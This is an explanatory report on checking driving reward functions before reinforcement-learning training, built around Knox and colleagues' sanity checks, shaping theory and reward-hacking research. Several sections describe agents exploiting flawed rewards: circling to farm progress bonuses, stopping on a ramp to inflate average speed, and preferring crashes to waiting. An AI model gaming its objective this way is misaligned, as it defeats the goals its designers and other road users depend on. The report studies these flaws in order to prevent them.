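# Validating Reward Functions Before Training, and Why Autonomous Driving Has Few Tools for It

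## What is a reward function, and what would it mean to validate one before training?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to maximise the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. In a board game the rule is easy to write, because the game already defines winning and losing. For driving, somebody has to decide how many points to subtract for a collision and how many to add for a smooth ride, and the agent learns to maximise those points even if they don't reflect good driving. Validating the reward function before training means checking whether the points reflect good driving without having a trained agent to observe.

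### One drive, step by step

At each moment, a car crossing a junction is in some *state*, which consists of its own position and speed and those of the vehicles around it. It picks an *action*, such as braking or accelerating, and a fraction of a second later it is in a new state. The rule it uses to pick actions, which may involve chance, is its *policy*. The full sequence of states and actions in a drive is a *trajectory*. The reward function R takes a state s, the action a taken in that state and the next state s′, and returns a number, R(s, a, s′).

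Isele and colleagues trained an agent for such crossings in 2018. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the agent's rewards as −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision, and +1 for getting across. Where the view is clear, an attempt lasts at most 20 seconds.

Suppose a clean crossing takes ten seconds, or 50 steps. The rewards then add up to 50 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.5. A car that crashes after five seconds collects 25 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.25, and a car that sits at the line until the time runs out collects −1. This total is the *return* of the trajectory. For a trajectory τ with T states, Knox and colleagues write it as

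G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 1 to t = T − 1.

Through G, a reward function ranks drives. Here crossing comes above waiting, and waiting above crashing, and most people would agree with that order.

Policies are usually ranked by an average, because the same policy does not produce the same drive every time. The score of a policy π is its expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], which is the average of G over the drives the policy would produce from the situations in which it starts. A policy that crosses cleanly nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−10.25) = −0.575, while a policy that always waits scores −1. The reward function therefore ranks the car that crashes on every tenth crossing above the car that never sets off, even though its ranking of single drives looked sensible.

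Many training algorithms also count later rewards for less. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, give the standard form,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 this is the plain sum again. Isele and colleagues used 0.99, which sounds close enough to 1 to ignore. But at 0.99 per step, a bonus fifty steps away shrinks to about 0.61 of its value, and the two policies above come out almost level, at −0.61 for the one that crashes and −0.63 for the one that waits. Anyone checking a reward therefore has to settle γ first. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their own calculations. Their reason is that a drive has an end, and that most researchers discount in order to help the learning algorithm along, not because a crash matters less if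 it comes later.

### What goes into a driving reward

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into four categories: safety, progress, comfort and conformance to traffic rules. It sets aside terms whose only purpose is to help the agent learn. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new reward with a compact formula for each category.

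| Objective | Reward at one step |
|---|---|
| Safety | −(0.5 + 0.5 · v/V) on a collision |
| Progress | d / (V · Δt) |
| Comfort | −⅓ · (a/A + ω/(v · K) + j/(A/Δt)) |
| Traffic rules | −1 if the car breaks a rule, otherwise 0 |

Here v is the car's speed, V is its maximum speed, and d is the distance it covers towards the goal during a step of length Δt. Similarly, a is the car's acceleration, A is the largest acceleration allowed, and j is the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The steering rate is ω, and the tightest permitted curvature is K. The comfort quantities have to enter as magnitudes, because hard braking is negative acceleration and would otherwise increase the reward.

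Each of these terms involves a disputable choice. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which gives a scrape at walking pace the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Scaling the penalty by speed fixes that but still leaves a near miss unpenalized. Some designers therefore add a penalty whenever the time to collision (how long until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction) falls below a threshold.

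A progress term has problems that are easy to miss. If it measures distance or speed without regard to direction, the agent can earn reward by driving away from its destination. Measuring the fraction of the route covered avoids this, but Knox and colleagues point out another problem. A car that always stops exactly halfway covers the same fraction on average as a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others, so the progress term scores them equally. The researchers say they would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

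The most common fault in handling comfort is leaving it out, as nine works in Abouelazm and colleagues' review do. Most of the reviewed work covers only basic traffic rules, such as keeping to the lane and the speed limit, and none of it has a way to relax one rule when circumstances require it.

The designer then has to combine the terms. Most of the reviewed papers simply add them:

r = r_safety + r_progress + r_comfort + r_rules.

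A plain sum encodes priorities among the objectives in the scale of each term, where they are hard to see and easy to get wrong. The junction reward above is a plain sum, for example, and its −10 outweighs its +1. The reviewers' objection that a plain sum encodes no priority therefore seems slightly too strong.

A *weighted sum* brings them into the open by multiplying each term by its own weight:

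r = w₁ · r_safety + w₂ · r_progress + w₃ · r_comfort + w₄ · r_rules.

In the 2025 reward of Abouelazm and colleagues, progress has a weight of 1, driving style (keeping near a desired speed and the middle of the lane) 0.25, and comfort 0.0625, each a quarter of the one before. Events that end the drive, such as a collision, have a weight of 50. The weights determine how the reward trades one goal against another, and the published settings are enough to calculate these trade-offs. A car standing still loses 0.125 per step through the speed term, while a car breaking a traffic rule loses 1, so one step of rule-breaking is penalized as much as eight steps of waiting. The formula gives no way to tell whether eight is the right number, and probably nobody chose it on purpose.

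The remaining option is a *strict priority order*, or lexicographic order. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and compares two options on the top one. The next objective counts only if they tie, so a gain in comfort can never make up for a loss of safety. Two objectives can never rank equally, however, and exact ties are rare between noisy numerical estimates, so the lower objectives seldom count. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent under strict priority may give up a great deal of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and may end up not moving at all. Designers can soften the order with thresholds, which they must tune by hand, or with a Rulebook, a set of rules in which some pairs are left unranked. A priority order also gives each drive a list of returns, one per objective, instead of the single G that a sum would give,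 so any check that compares two values of G must be restated.

### Verification, validation and policy testing

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) phrases as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" The paper is about general-purpose AI, but the distinction also applies to reward functions. Verifying a reward function means checking that it satisfies properties written down in advance, for example that no drive ending in a collision has a higher return than staying put. Validating it means checking that it ranks behaviour as the people concerned would, and for a car those people include pedestrians and regulators as well as passengers.

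A reward can pass verification but fail validation. The junction reward satisfies the property just given, since the penalty is at least 10 for every crash and 1 for waiting until time runs out. Yet it still ranks the policy that crashes one time in ten above the policy that waits. Someone could, and probably should, add a property to rule that out, but the list of properties will always be a guess at what matters.

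*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the problem in terms of verification theorems, which have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a theorem can mislead because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, the designer of a cleaning machine might ask for dirt collected instead of a clean floor. There is no way to prove that ψ is the right requirement, because "desirable" has no formal definition.

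*Policy testing*, by contrast, means training an agent on the reward and then watching it drive. Abouelazm and colleagues evaluated the 2025 reward this way. They trained agents on partial and complete versions of it and counted the outcomes at simulated intersections the agents had not seen before. In the densest traffic, the agent with the complete reward still collided in 38.8% of runs, against 62.7% for an agent trained without the risk term. These figures are useful, but they depend on the learning algorithm and training budget as well as the reward.

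### What a check needs

Checks that come before training differ most in what a person has to have in hand to run them.

Some checks need only the formula. A reader can spot a missing objective, a comfort term with the wrong sign, or two terms that penalise the same thing, and can work out exchange rates like the eight steps of waiting above. Several of Knox and colleagues' eight sanity checks are of this kind. Reading the formula takes almost no effort, but it is a poor way to see how small rewards add up over a drive of several hundred steps.

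This check requires a set of trajectories. One computes G for each and compares the resulting order with the order people would give. The trajectories can be recorded or simulated drives, but they can also be much less detailed. Knox and colleagues estimated the return of a crash and of a parked car without specifying either state by state, and the junction sums above work the same way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, go further and use imagined trajectories. Each is only a list of totals, one for every feature in the reward, drawn at random from a plausible range. Many describe drives that could not physically happen, but the researchers argue that a preference between two of them can still help show what a reward should value. With any such set, the check leaves open whether the two orders would match on drives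 outside it.

The most demanding checks also need a model of the environment that describes which states can follow which. A program can then search for a bad drive with a high return, without anyone having to think of it beforehand. A well-known example is a car that circles forever, collecting a reward for progress on each lap. Whether that can happen depends on the road layout and on how the reward measures progress, so inspecting the formula or a set of ordinary drives is unlikely to reveal it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes formal verification in these terms, as a check of formal requirements, usually by machine, against all possible executions of a system. The check covers only the executions in the model, so the result still depends on the assumption φ. This kind of check also overlaps somewhat with training, because computing the best policy in a small model is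 the same problem that training is meant to solve approximately in a large one.

A computer can easily add up rewards and compare two totals, but a test also needs cases, meaning the drives or situations to try, and verdicts on which behaviour is better. A check is usefully automatic only if the cases, the verdicts and the comparison can all be produced without a person judging each case. The comparison of a crash with a parked car is therefore a manual check, because the researchers picked the two drives and supplied the verdict themselves, reasonably presuming that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic framework for driving rewards when they wrote their review.

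The definition does allow a person to write a general rule once, such as "of two otherwise equal drives, the one without a collision is better," which a program could then apply to a million pairs. Software testers call the source of correct verdicts a *test oracle*, and a rule like this is good enough for easy pairs. But it doesn't settle whether eight steps of waiting are better or worse than one step over the speed limit, and the weights in a driving reward decide trade-offs of this sort. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose test domains include highway driving, have a large language model label such pairs from a written description of the task's aims, so that no person has to judge each one. However, they use the labels to build a new reward, not to test an existing one, and a tester who borrowed the idea would have to check how closely the language model's labels match the judgments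 of the people on the road.

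## Why not judge a reward by the driving it produces?

How an agent drives depends on more than its reward, so a bad reward can produce acceptable driving until somebody changes a setting. Most designers still judge a reward by the driving it produces, if they check it at all. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch the agent drive, adjust the reward and train again. All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. The method is appealing because good driving is the goal, and a trained agent shows directly how well it drives.

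### One parked car, several explanations

Suppose an agent trained on the junction reward never pulls away from the line. A clean crossing returns 0.5 and waiting returns −1, so the reward favours crossing if the agent can do it safely. But if the agent crashes on a fraction c of its attempts, an attempt returns 0.5 − 10.75c on average, which is less than −1 once c exceeds about 14%. An agent that crashes on one in five attempts early in training therefore does better by waiting, and if it stops attempting to cross, it doesn't learn to cross safely. Longer training or an algorithm that explores more might get it moving. A designer who sees only the stationary car may instead blame the collision penalty and reduce it. That would probably get the car moving too, but with a reward that tolerates more crashes.

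It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame the learning algorithm for a fault in the reward. A car that crashes a lot may have learned badly, or it may have learned exactly the behaviour the reward favours. A loophole is undesired behaviour that earns a high return. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes loopholes to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which has in a sense worked well if it finds one.

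Knox and colleagues suggest checking for a loophole in the reward by changing a bad drive as little as possible to remove the fault, then estimating the return of both versions. If the bad version earns more, the reward probably contains a loophole. If it earns less, the algorithm or the amount of training is the more likely cause. Readers of published work often lack the numbers to do this. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight papers that used *reward shaping*, extra reward that hints at how to drive, and only three reported the return their agents achieved. For the other five, it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed to frequent collisions and how much weak learning did.

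### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Repeated tuning can also overfit the reward, because a reward adjusted until one agent behaves well may suit only that agent. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured this problem in Hungry Thirsty, a toy world consisting of a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers let each number take one of nine values and discarded the combinations that were plainly wrong, which left 5,196 rewards.

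They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the return each action will lead to. They then ranked the rewards by how long the agents had gone without hunger, changed one training setting, and ranked them again. The two rankings would be similar if a reward's quality depended mostly on the reward itself. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates). It ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between pairs of discount factors.

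Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards and four algorithms, five of the six pairs of algorithms gave values between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth gave 0.25. Under one reward, agents trained with one algorithm spent about 232,000 of a million training steps fed, while agents trained with another spent 107.

The experiment's design makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so some change in the rankings is legitimate there. The learning-rate comparison is cleaner because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best. The scores also cover all of training, so a reward that agents learn from slowly ranks low even if they end up behaving well. Still, a designer who tunes a reward on one set-up mostly learns how well that reward works with that set-up.

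Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for the same world, choose an algorithm and train the best agent they could in an hour. To check the rewards alone, without a learning agent, the researchers used a standard method for small problems to compute the best policy for each reward directly, then compared it with the best policy for the real goal. Five of the 30 rewards failed in the easiest layouts, and 16 failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

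The usual cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed without adding up the scores. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 a step. Adding up the rewards for one round trip to the food by hand would probably have exposed the problem.

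Booth and colleagues also found overfitting. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a reward the participant had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 participants they could assess met this lenient criterion. All but one of the 30 "experts" were students, and the study used a single toy world. Professional teams have more time and experience, but their rewards are much harder to write.

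Training was slow even in this toy world. A single agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train with the more modern algorithms, so the researchers cut their 5,196 rewards to 107. Training ten agents on each of the 5,196 rewards, one after another, would have taken between 108 and 397 days for one algorithm.

### The blocked road

A few lines of arithmetic can reveal some reward flaws. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle that blocks its path. A human driver would wait, but an agent might drive into the obstacle because the penalties for making no progress eventually add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

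Take a reward that subtracts 100 for a crash, which ends the drive, and 1 for every second of waiting, with one-second steps. Without discounting, a wait of N seconds costs N, so crashing at once is the cheaper option whenever the wait would last more than 100 seconds. With a discount factor γ, the same wait costs

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ),

and waiting forever costs 1 / (1 − γ).

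| Discount factor | Cost of waiting forever | Cost of crashing now | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | 100 | crashing, if the wait exceeds 100 seconds |
| 0.995 | 200 | 100 | crashing, if the wait exceeds about 138 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | a tie |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100 | waiting |

A designer who trained at 0.95 would see a patient car and might conclude that the reward was sound. If a colleague later raised γ to 0.995 so that the agent would plan further ahead, crashing would score better than waiting under the same reward. Staying at 0.95 is a poor remedy because it also shrinks the penalty for distant accidents. A crash one minute ahead would count for only 4.6, about as much as five seconds of waiting now.

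The length of a step matters in the same way. Knox, in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, notes that driving agents often act every tenth of a second, and that at γ = 0.99 a reward 22.9 seconds away then keeps only a tenth of its value. If the example above used such steps and kept the penalty at 1 per second, the total penalty for waiting forever would be 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 instead of 100. Waiting would then be clearly better instead of tied, even though nobody's view of crashes had changed.

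Knox recommends keeping the discount used in training separate from the definition of the task. It therefore makes sense to compute the sum twice, once with γ = 1 to see which driving the reward function favors, and once with the training discount to see which driving the agent will learn to prefer if training goes well.

The details that Knox and colleagues collected are enough to try this on published rewards. The junction reward of Isele and colleagues penalizes waiting by 0.05 per second and a crash by 10, so without discounting, waiting more than 200 seconds is worse than crashing. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Isele's team used, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 1, so the comparison no longer reveals the problem. The episodes also ended after 20 or 60 seconds, too soon for the waiting penalty to reach that of a crash even without discounting.

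Jianyu Chen and colleagues' 2019 reward for city driving comes out worse. It subtracts 1 for each second the car is stationary and 10 for a crash, so waiting more than ten seconds is penalized more than crashing. Discounting only raises that threshold to about twelve seconds, well inside the 50-second limit. Leaving the lane subtracts just 1 and also ends the drive. The reward therefore gives an agent no reason to wait at an obstacle. This doesn't prove that a trained agent would swerve or crash, since it might never meet an obstacle in training.

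### When is an imperfect reward safe to maximise?

These examples suggest fixing the collision penalty and moving on. There is a more general difficulty, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state precisely. They compare a *true reward*, which captures what people want, with a *proxy*, the reward the designer actually wrote. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

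J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower it under the true reward.

Two rewards can rank every certain outcome the same way and still fail this test, as the junction example shows. Suppose the true reward is the same as the junction reward except that the penalty for a crash is 100 instead of 10. If the only policies are "always crash", "always wait" and "always cross", both rewards put them in the same order and the pair is unhackable. Now add the policy that crashes on every tenth crossing. The junction reward, which is the proxy here, ranks it above waiting, as before, but under the true reward it scores about −9.6, far below waiting.

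Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. When the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy can be described by how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of those frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward has an uphill direction in the space of policies. If two rewards have different uphill directions, some small change to the policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that change.

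The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, provided the policies don't all behave identically, but they are easy to miss. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any of three rooms that its owner values equally. A proxy that ignores one room is unhackable, but one that ignores two is hackable because it ranks cleaning the remaining room above cleaning both of the others. Roughly, leaving things out is harmless only if everything omitted matters no more, in total, than any single thing that remains. Designers who leave comfort out of a driving reward are assuming that it matters no more than any single term they keep.

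The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it counts a reward as hackable if it misorders any two policies, however small the difference between them and however unlikely the agent is to find them. Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, under which hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a baseline policy. For traffic, the baseline could be typical human driving. This standard seems closer to what a regulator would ask, but applying it requires knowing how the optimised agent would drive.

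### Loopholes that small agents miss

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on the proxies, varied the size of the neural networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand, and scored the agents on the true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly and the agent's behaviour changed once the network passed a certain size.

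Four of the proxies concerned traffic. The agent controlled some of the cars, a model of human drivers controlled the others, and the true goal was short commutes without much acceleration. Three of these proxies did harm: one penalised lane changes too lightly, one measured speed only near a merge, and one rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. The fourth, which penalised acceleration too lightly, did no harm.

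A car can raise the last of these scores by staying on the ramp, even though the proxy sounds like the original goal in different words. Small networks learned to merge the car into traffic, slowing the others a little, while larger ones kept it stopped on the ramp. Suppose twenty cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second, and a merging car would bring all twenty-one to an average of 28. If the car stays stopped on the ramp, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21 ≈ 28.6, so the proxy score is higher even though that car never completes its trip.

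This result supports both sides of the argument. A designer who had tested only the small network would have approved the reward, so driving that looks fine is weak evidence that the reward is fine. But people learned of the flaw because a capable agent found it. A person reading the formula might well not think of parking the car, although the averaging is easy once they do.

An easier statistical check would have missed several of the bad proxies. Pan and colleagues correlated the proxy return with the true return over 30 simulated runs from each of a set of agents. The correlation was positive in most cases, and agents still exploited the difference between the two returns. Only the average-speed proxy showed a negative correlation. Rewards learned from data have a similar problem. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that a learned reward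 can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best available, mainly because optimisation takes the agent into situations the data covered poorly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small theoretical example of this for systems that answer prompts, in which optimising a reward that looks predictive in training lowers the share of answers people would accept.

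Watching the trained agents is not a reliable remedy either. Pan and colleagues tried to flag bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. The agents were small networks that controlled the flow of many cars in simplified traffic, not one car's journey, so the results are weak evidence of how often a modern driving agent would find a loophole. It is still worrying that more capable agents tended to exploit the reward's flaws more.

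### What training is still for

A training run reveals loopholes nobody thought of, and it also shows whether an agent can learn from the reward at all. A reward can rank every policy correctly and still be useless for learning. If the junction's collision penalty were 1,000, an attempt would earn more on average than waiting only if the agent crashed less than about once in 670 tries. An untrained agent crashes more often than that, so it may learn to stand still and never discover that driving well would earn more.

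Knox and colleagues argue against keeping the penalty low for this reason, as some designers would, because the right penalty for a crash shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably, or beginning with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Both ideas seem sensible, and the second leaves the final reward unchanged. But the researchers list a practical demonstration as future work, and calculations on the reward can't replace it.

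Trial and error is not always bad practice. Knox and colleagues accept it for tuning a separate shaping reward, which is part of the teaching method rather than the task definition. They also accept it when watching an agent changes the designer's view of good driving. For example, a designer who had never considered a car abandoned on a ramp learns something about their own priorities from seeing one, and should change the reward to match.

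A check before training can replace the training runs that designers now use to discover that a crash scores higher than waiting, or that a bonus rewards driving in circles. It can also show that the reward didn't cause a particular bad drive, so designers don't retune it needlessly. It can't find behaviour that nobody has imagined, unless a program can exhaustively search a model of the road, and it can't show that a given algorithm will learn to drive. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating the learned policy before deployment, and early checks on the reward don't remove the need for this. Bad drives found in those tests are worth keeping, because each can be paired with a corrected version and used to check the next reward before training.

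## Which flaws do the eight sanity checks find in published driving rewards?

Most of the published driving rewards for which Knox and colleagues could calculate returns give a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. They found this by adding up the rewards for a few roughly sketched drives, without training an agent. This comparison is one of the eight sanity checks they propose, and the rewards also did badly on several of the others.

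*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. These include every paper the researchers could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. The researchers picked ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to those papers' authors for details the papers left out. The counts below therefore describe academic work from 2017 to 2020 and aren't evidence about the rewards that car companies use internally.

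The checks test for unsafe reward shaping, preference orderings that differ from people's, too much tolerance of risk, loopholes, missing attributes, redundant attributes, design by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem. In the 2021 preprint, Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first four as a fault in the reward, and failure on any of the last four as a warning that something may be wrong. In the 2023 journal version, they also treat missing attributes as a fault, which leaves three warnings.

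### Hints mixed in with goals

The standard textbooks advise designers to reward the outcomes they want and let the agent work out how to achieve them. Shaping goes against this advice because it rewards behaviour that usually leads to a good outcome. Of the 19 rewards, 13 clearly include shaping, two arguably do, and four don't. The shaped behaviours include staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, not changing lanes and steering straight ahead, and one reward penalises having the turn signal on.

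Most of these are sensible habits, but each is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian. Some cases are hard to classify. One of the two arguable rewards encourages the car to keep to the right when that lane is free. Some US states require this by law, so whether the term is a hint or a goal depends on where the car is driving.

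Genuine goals can also conflict with each other. A penalty for fuel use, for example, discourages a car from accelerating even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues answer that if the weights are correct, a trade between two genuine goals makes the drive better overall, whereas trading safety for lane-centring only gains more of something nobody wanted for its own sake. This seems right in principle, but few driving rewards have weights that anyone has justified.

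Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, which adds hints to the reward to guide learning. None of the eight separated the hints from the real goals or discussed whether the hints were safe to add, and only two acknowledged using shaping. In one of those two, Jaritz and colleagues trained an agent to play a racing game. Only that paper mentions a harmful effect of shaping, that the car keeps to the middle of the track when a faster line is available.

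This practice has continued since the survey. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists rewards for reaching waypoints, for pointing along the lane, and a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car would earn that last bonus indefinitely.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

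Randløv and Alstrøm described a classic failure of shaping in 1998. They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a short chain of positions. The reward is −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal, with a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward therefore earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, enough round trips earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this, because a round trip then earns no net bonus.

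Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this cure in a general form, known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a drive of N steps. The potential of each state in between enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the car arrives there and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two cancel exactly. Only the two ends remain:

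G_shaped = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the potential of the final state is zero, the returns of all drives from a given start shift by the same amount, so the full ranking of policies stays the same.

The condition on the final state matters for driving because a drive can end in several ways. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings, worth 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively, the shaped reward is higher for the worthless ending at any discount factor above about 0.1. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a training run stops, including when time runs out.

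Suppose a route is 1,000 metres long, there is no discounting, and the potential is minus the remaining distance in hundreds of metres. A car earns 1 for every 100 metres it moves closer to the end of the route and loses 1 for every 100 metres it moves away, so driving in circles earns nothing overall. The table shows the total shaping reward for three drives, with and without the correction.

| Drive | Potential kept at the end | Potential set to zero at the end |
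|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes halfway | 5 | 10 |
| Stays parked until time runs out | 0 | 10 |

Without the correction, the hint gives the crash 5 points more than the parked car. The correction credits the wrecked car with the 500 metres it never drove, but this does no harm because all three drives then get the same 10 points from the hint. Only the true reward affects how they rank.

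Ng and his co-authors also showed that any other form of added reward can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised every change to a reward that keeps the best policies the same.

A designer can also get the benefit of shaping without changing the reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent makes the same updates if it receives no shaping reward but starts with the potentials as its estimates of future return. This fits the textbook advice to put hints in the agent's starting point rather than in the reward. However, Knox warns that people often overlook the assumptions behind potential-based shaping. One is that the agent keeps a separate entry for every state, which a driving agent with a neural network does not.

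### When crashing scores better than parking

The second check takes two drives that people can easily rank and tests whether the worse one gets the lower return. A single disagreement shows a flaw, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer one drive to the other.

Knox and colleagues compared the return from a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the return from staying parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards. The tenth, by Huegle and colleagues, is for a simulated highway where collisions appear to be impossible.

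Two of the nine rewards appeared earlier in this report: the junction reward of Isele and colleagues and the city reward of Jianyu Chen and colleagues. LeTS-Drive, by Cai and colleagues, steers a car through a crowd of pedestrians, and the agent of Min and colleagues drives on a highway. The reward of Dosovitskiy and colleagues came with the CARLA simulator, and three other teams, led by Liang, Wang and Toromanoff, also trained in CARLA. The ninth reward, from Jaritz and colleagues, is for a racing game. The table gives undiscounted returns.

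| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Full drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai (pedestrians) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Isele (junction) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Chen (roundabout) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Dosovitskiy (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Min (highway) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Liang (CARLA) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Wang (CARLA) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Toromanoff (CARLA) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
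| Jaritz (racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The article's appendix lists −515.71 for the crash under Cai's reward function, which is probably an error. The formula beside it gives about −2,342, and only that value yields the indifference point the article reports.

Only the rewards of Cai and Isele rank the parked car above the crash. The other seven rank the crash higher, although the one for the racing game shouldn't count for much, since nobody expects real-world caution there. The researchers didn't calculate returns for the nine publications they didn't study closely, but after reading those rewards, they suspect a similar share would fail.

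All seven rewards that fail give the agent points at every step for driving well, usually for speed or distance, and subtract too little for a crash to cancel those points. The racing game's reward has no collision penalty at all. The two rewards that pass give no points along the way. In Liang's reward, a car at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting another vehicle, so it earns back the collision penalty in less than a fifth of a second. It loses 1,000 points for one second in the oncoming lane, ten times the collision penalty. In the CARLA reward, each metre of progress earns 1 point and the penalty for total collision damage is 0.00002, equal to the reward for two hundredths of a millimetre of progress.

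Under these seven rewards, a full drive still scores at least about twice as much as a crash halfway, so an agent trained on one of them would not necessarily crash on purpose. The flaw matters when the agent is unlikely to finish the drive. A human driver can stay home in a blizzard, but under these rewards even a certain crash halfway scores better than not setting off, so no level of danger makes staying parked the better choice.

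These returns depend on assumptions about speed, route length and the duration of a step, and the researchers invite readers to try different ones. For Min's reward they assumed 30 steps per second, because the first author didn't know the true figure. At only one step per second, half a kilometre at 80 km/h would still take 22.5 steps and earn 22.5 points, more than the 10-point crash penalty. Discounting doesn't fix Liang's reward either. At the paper's discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first second of driving earns about 390 points, while a crash half a minute away has almost no effect on the total.

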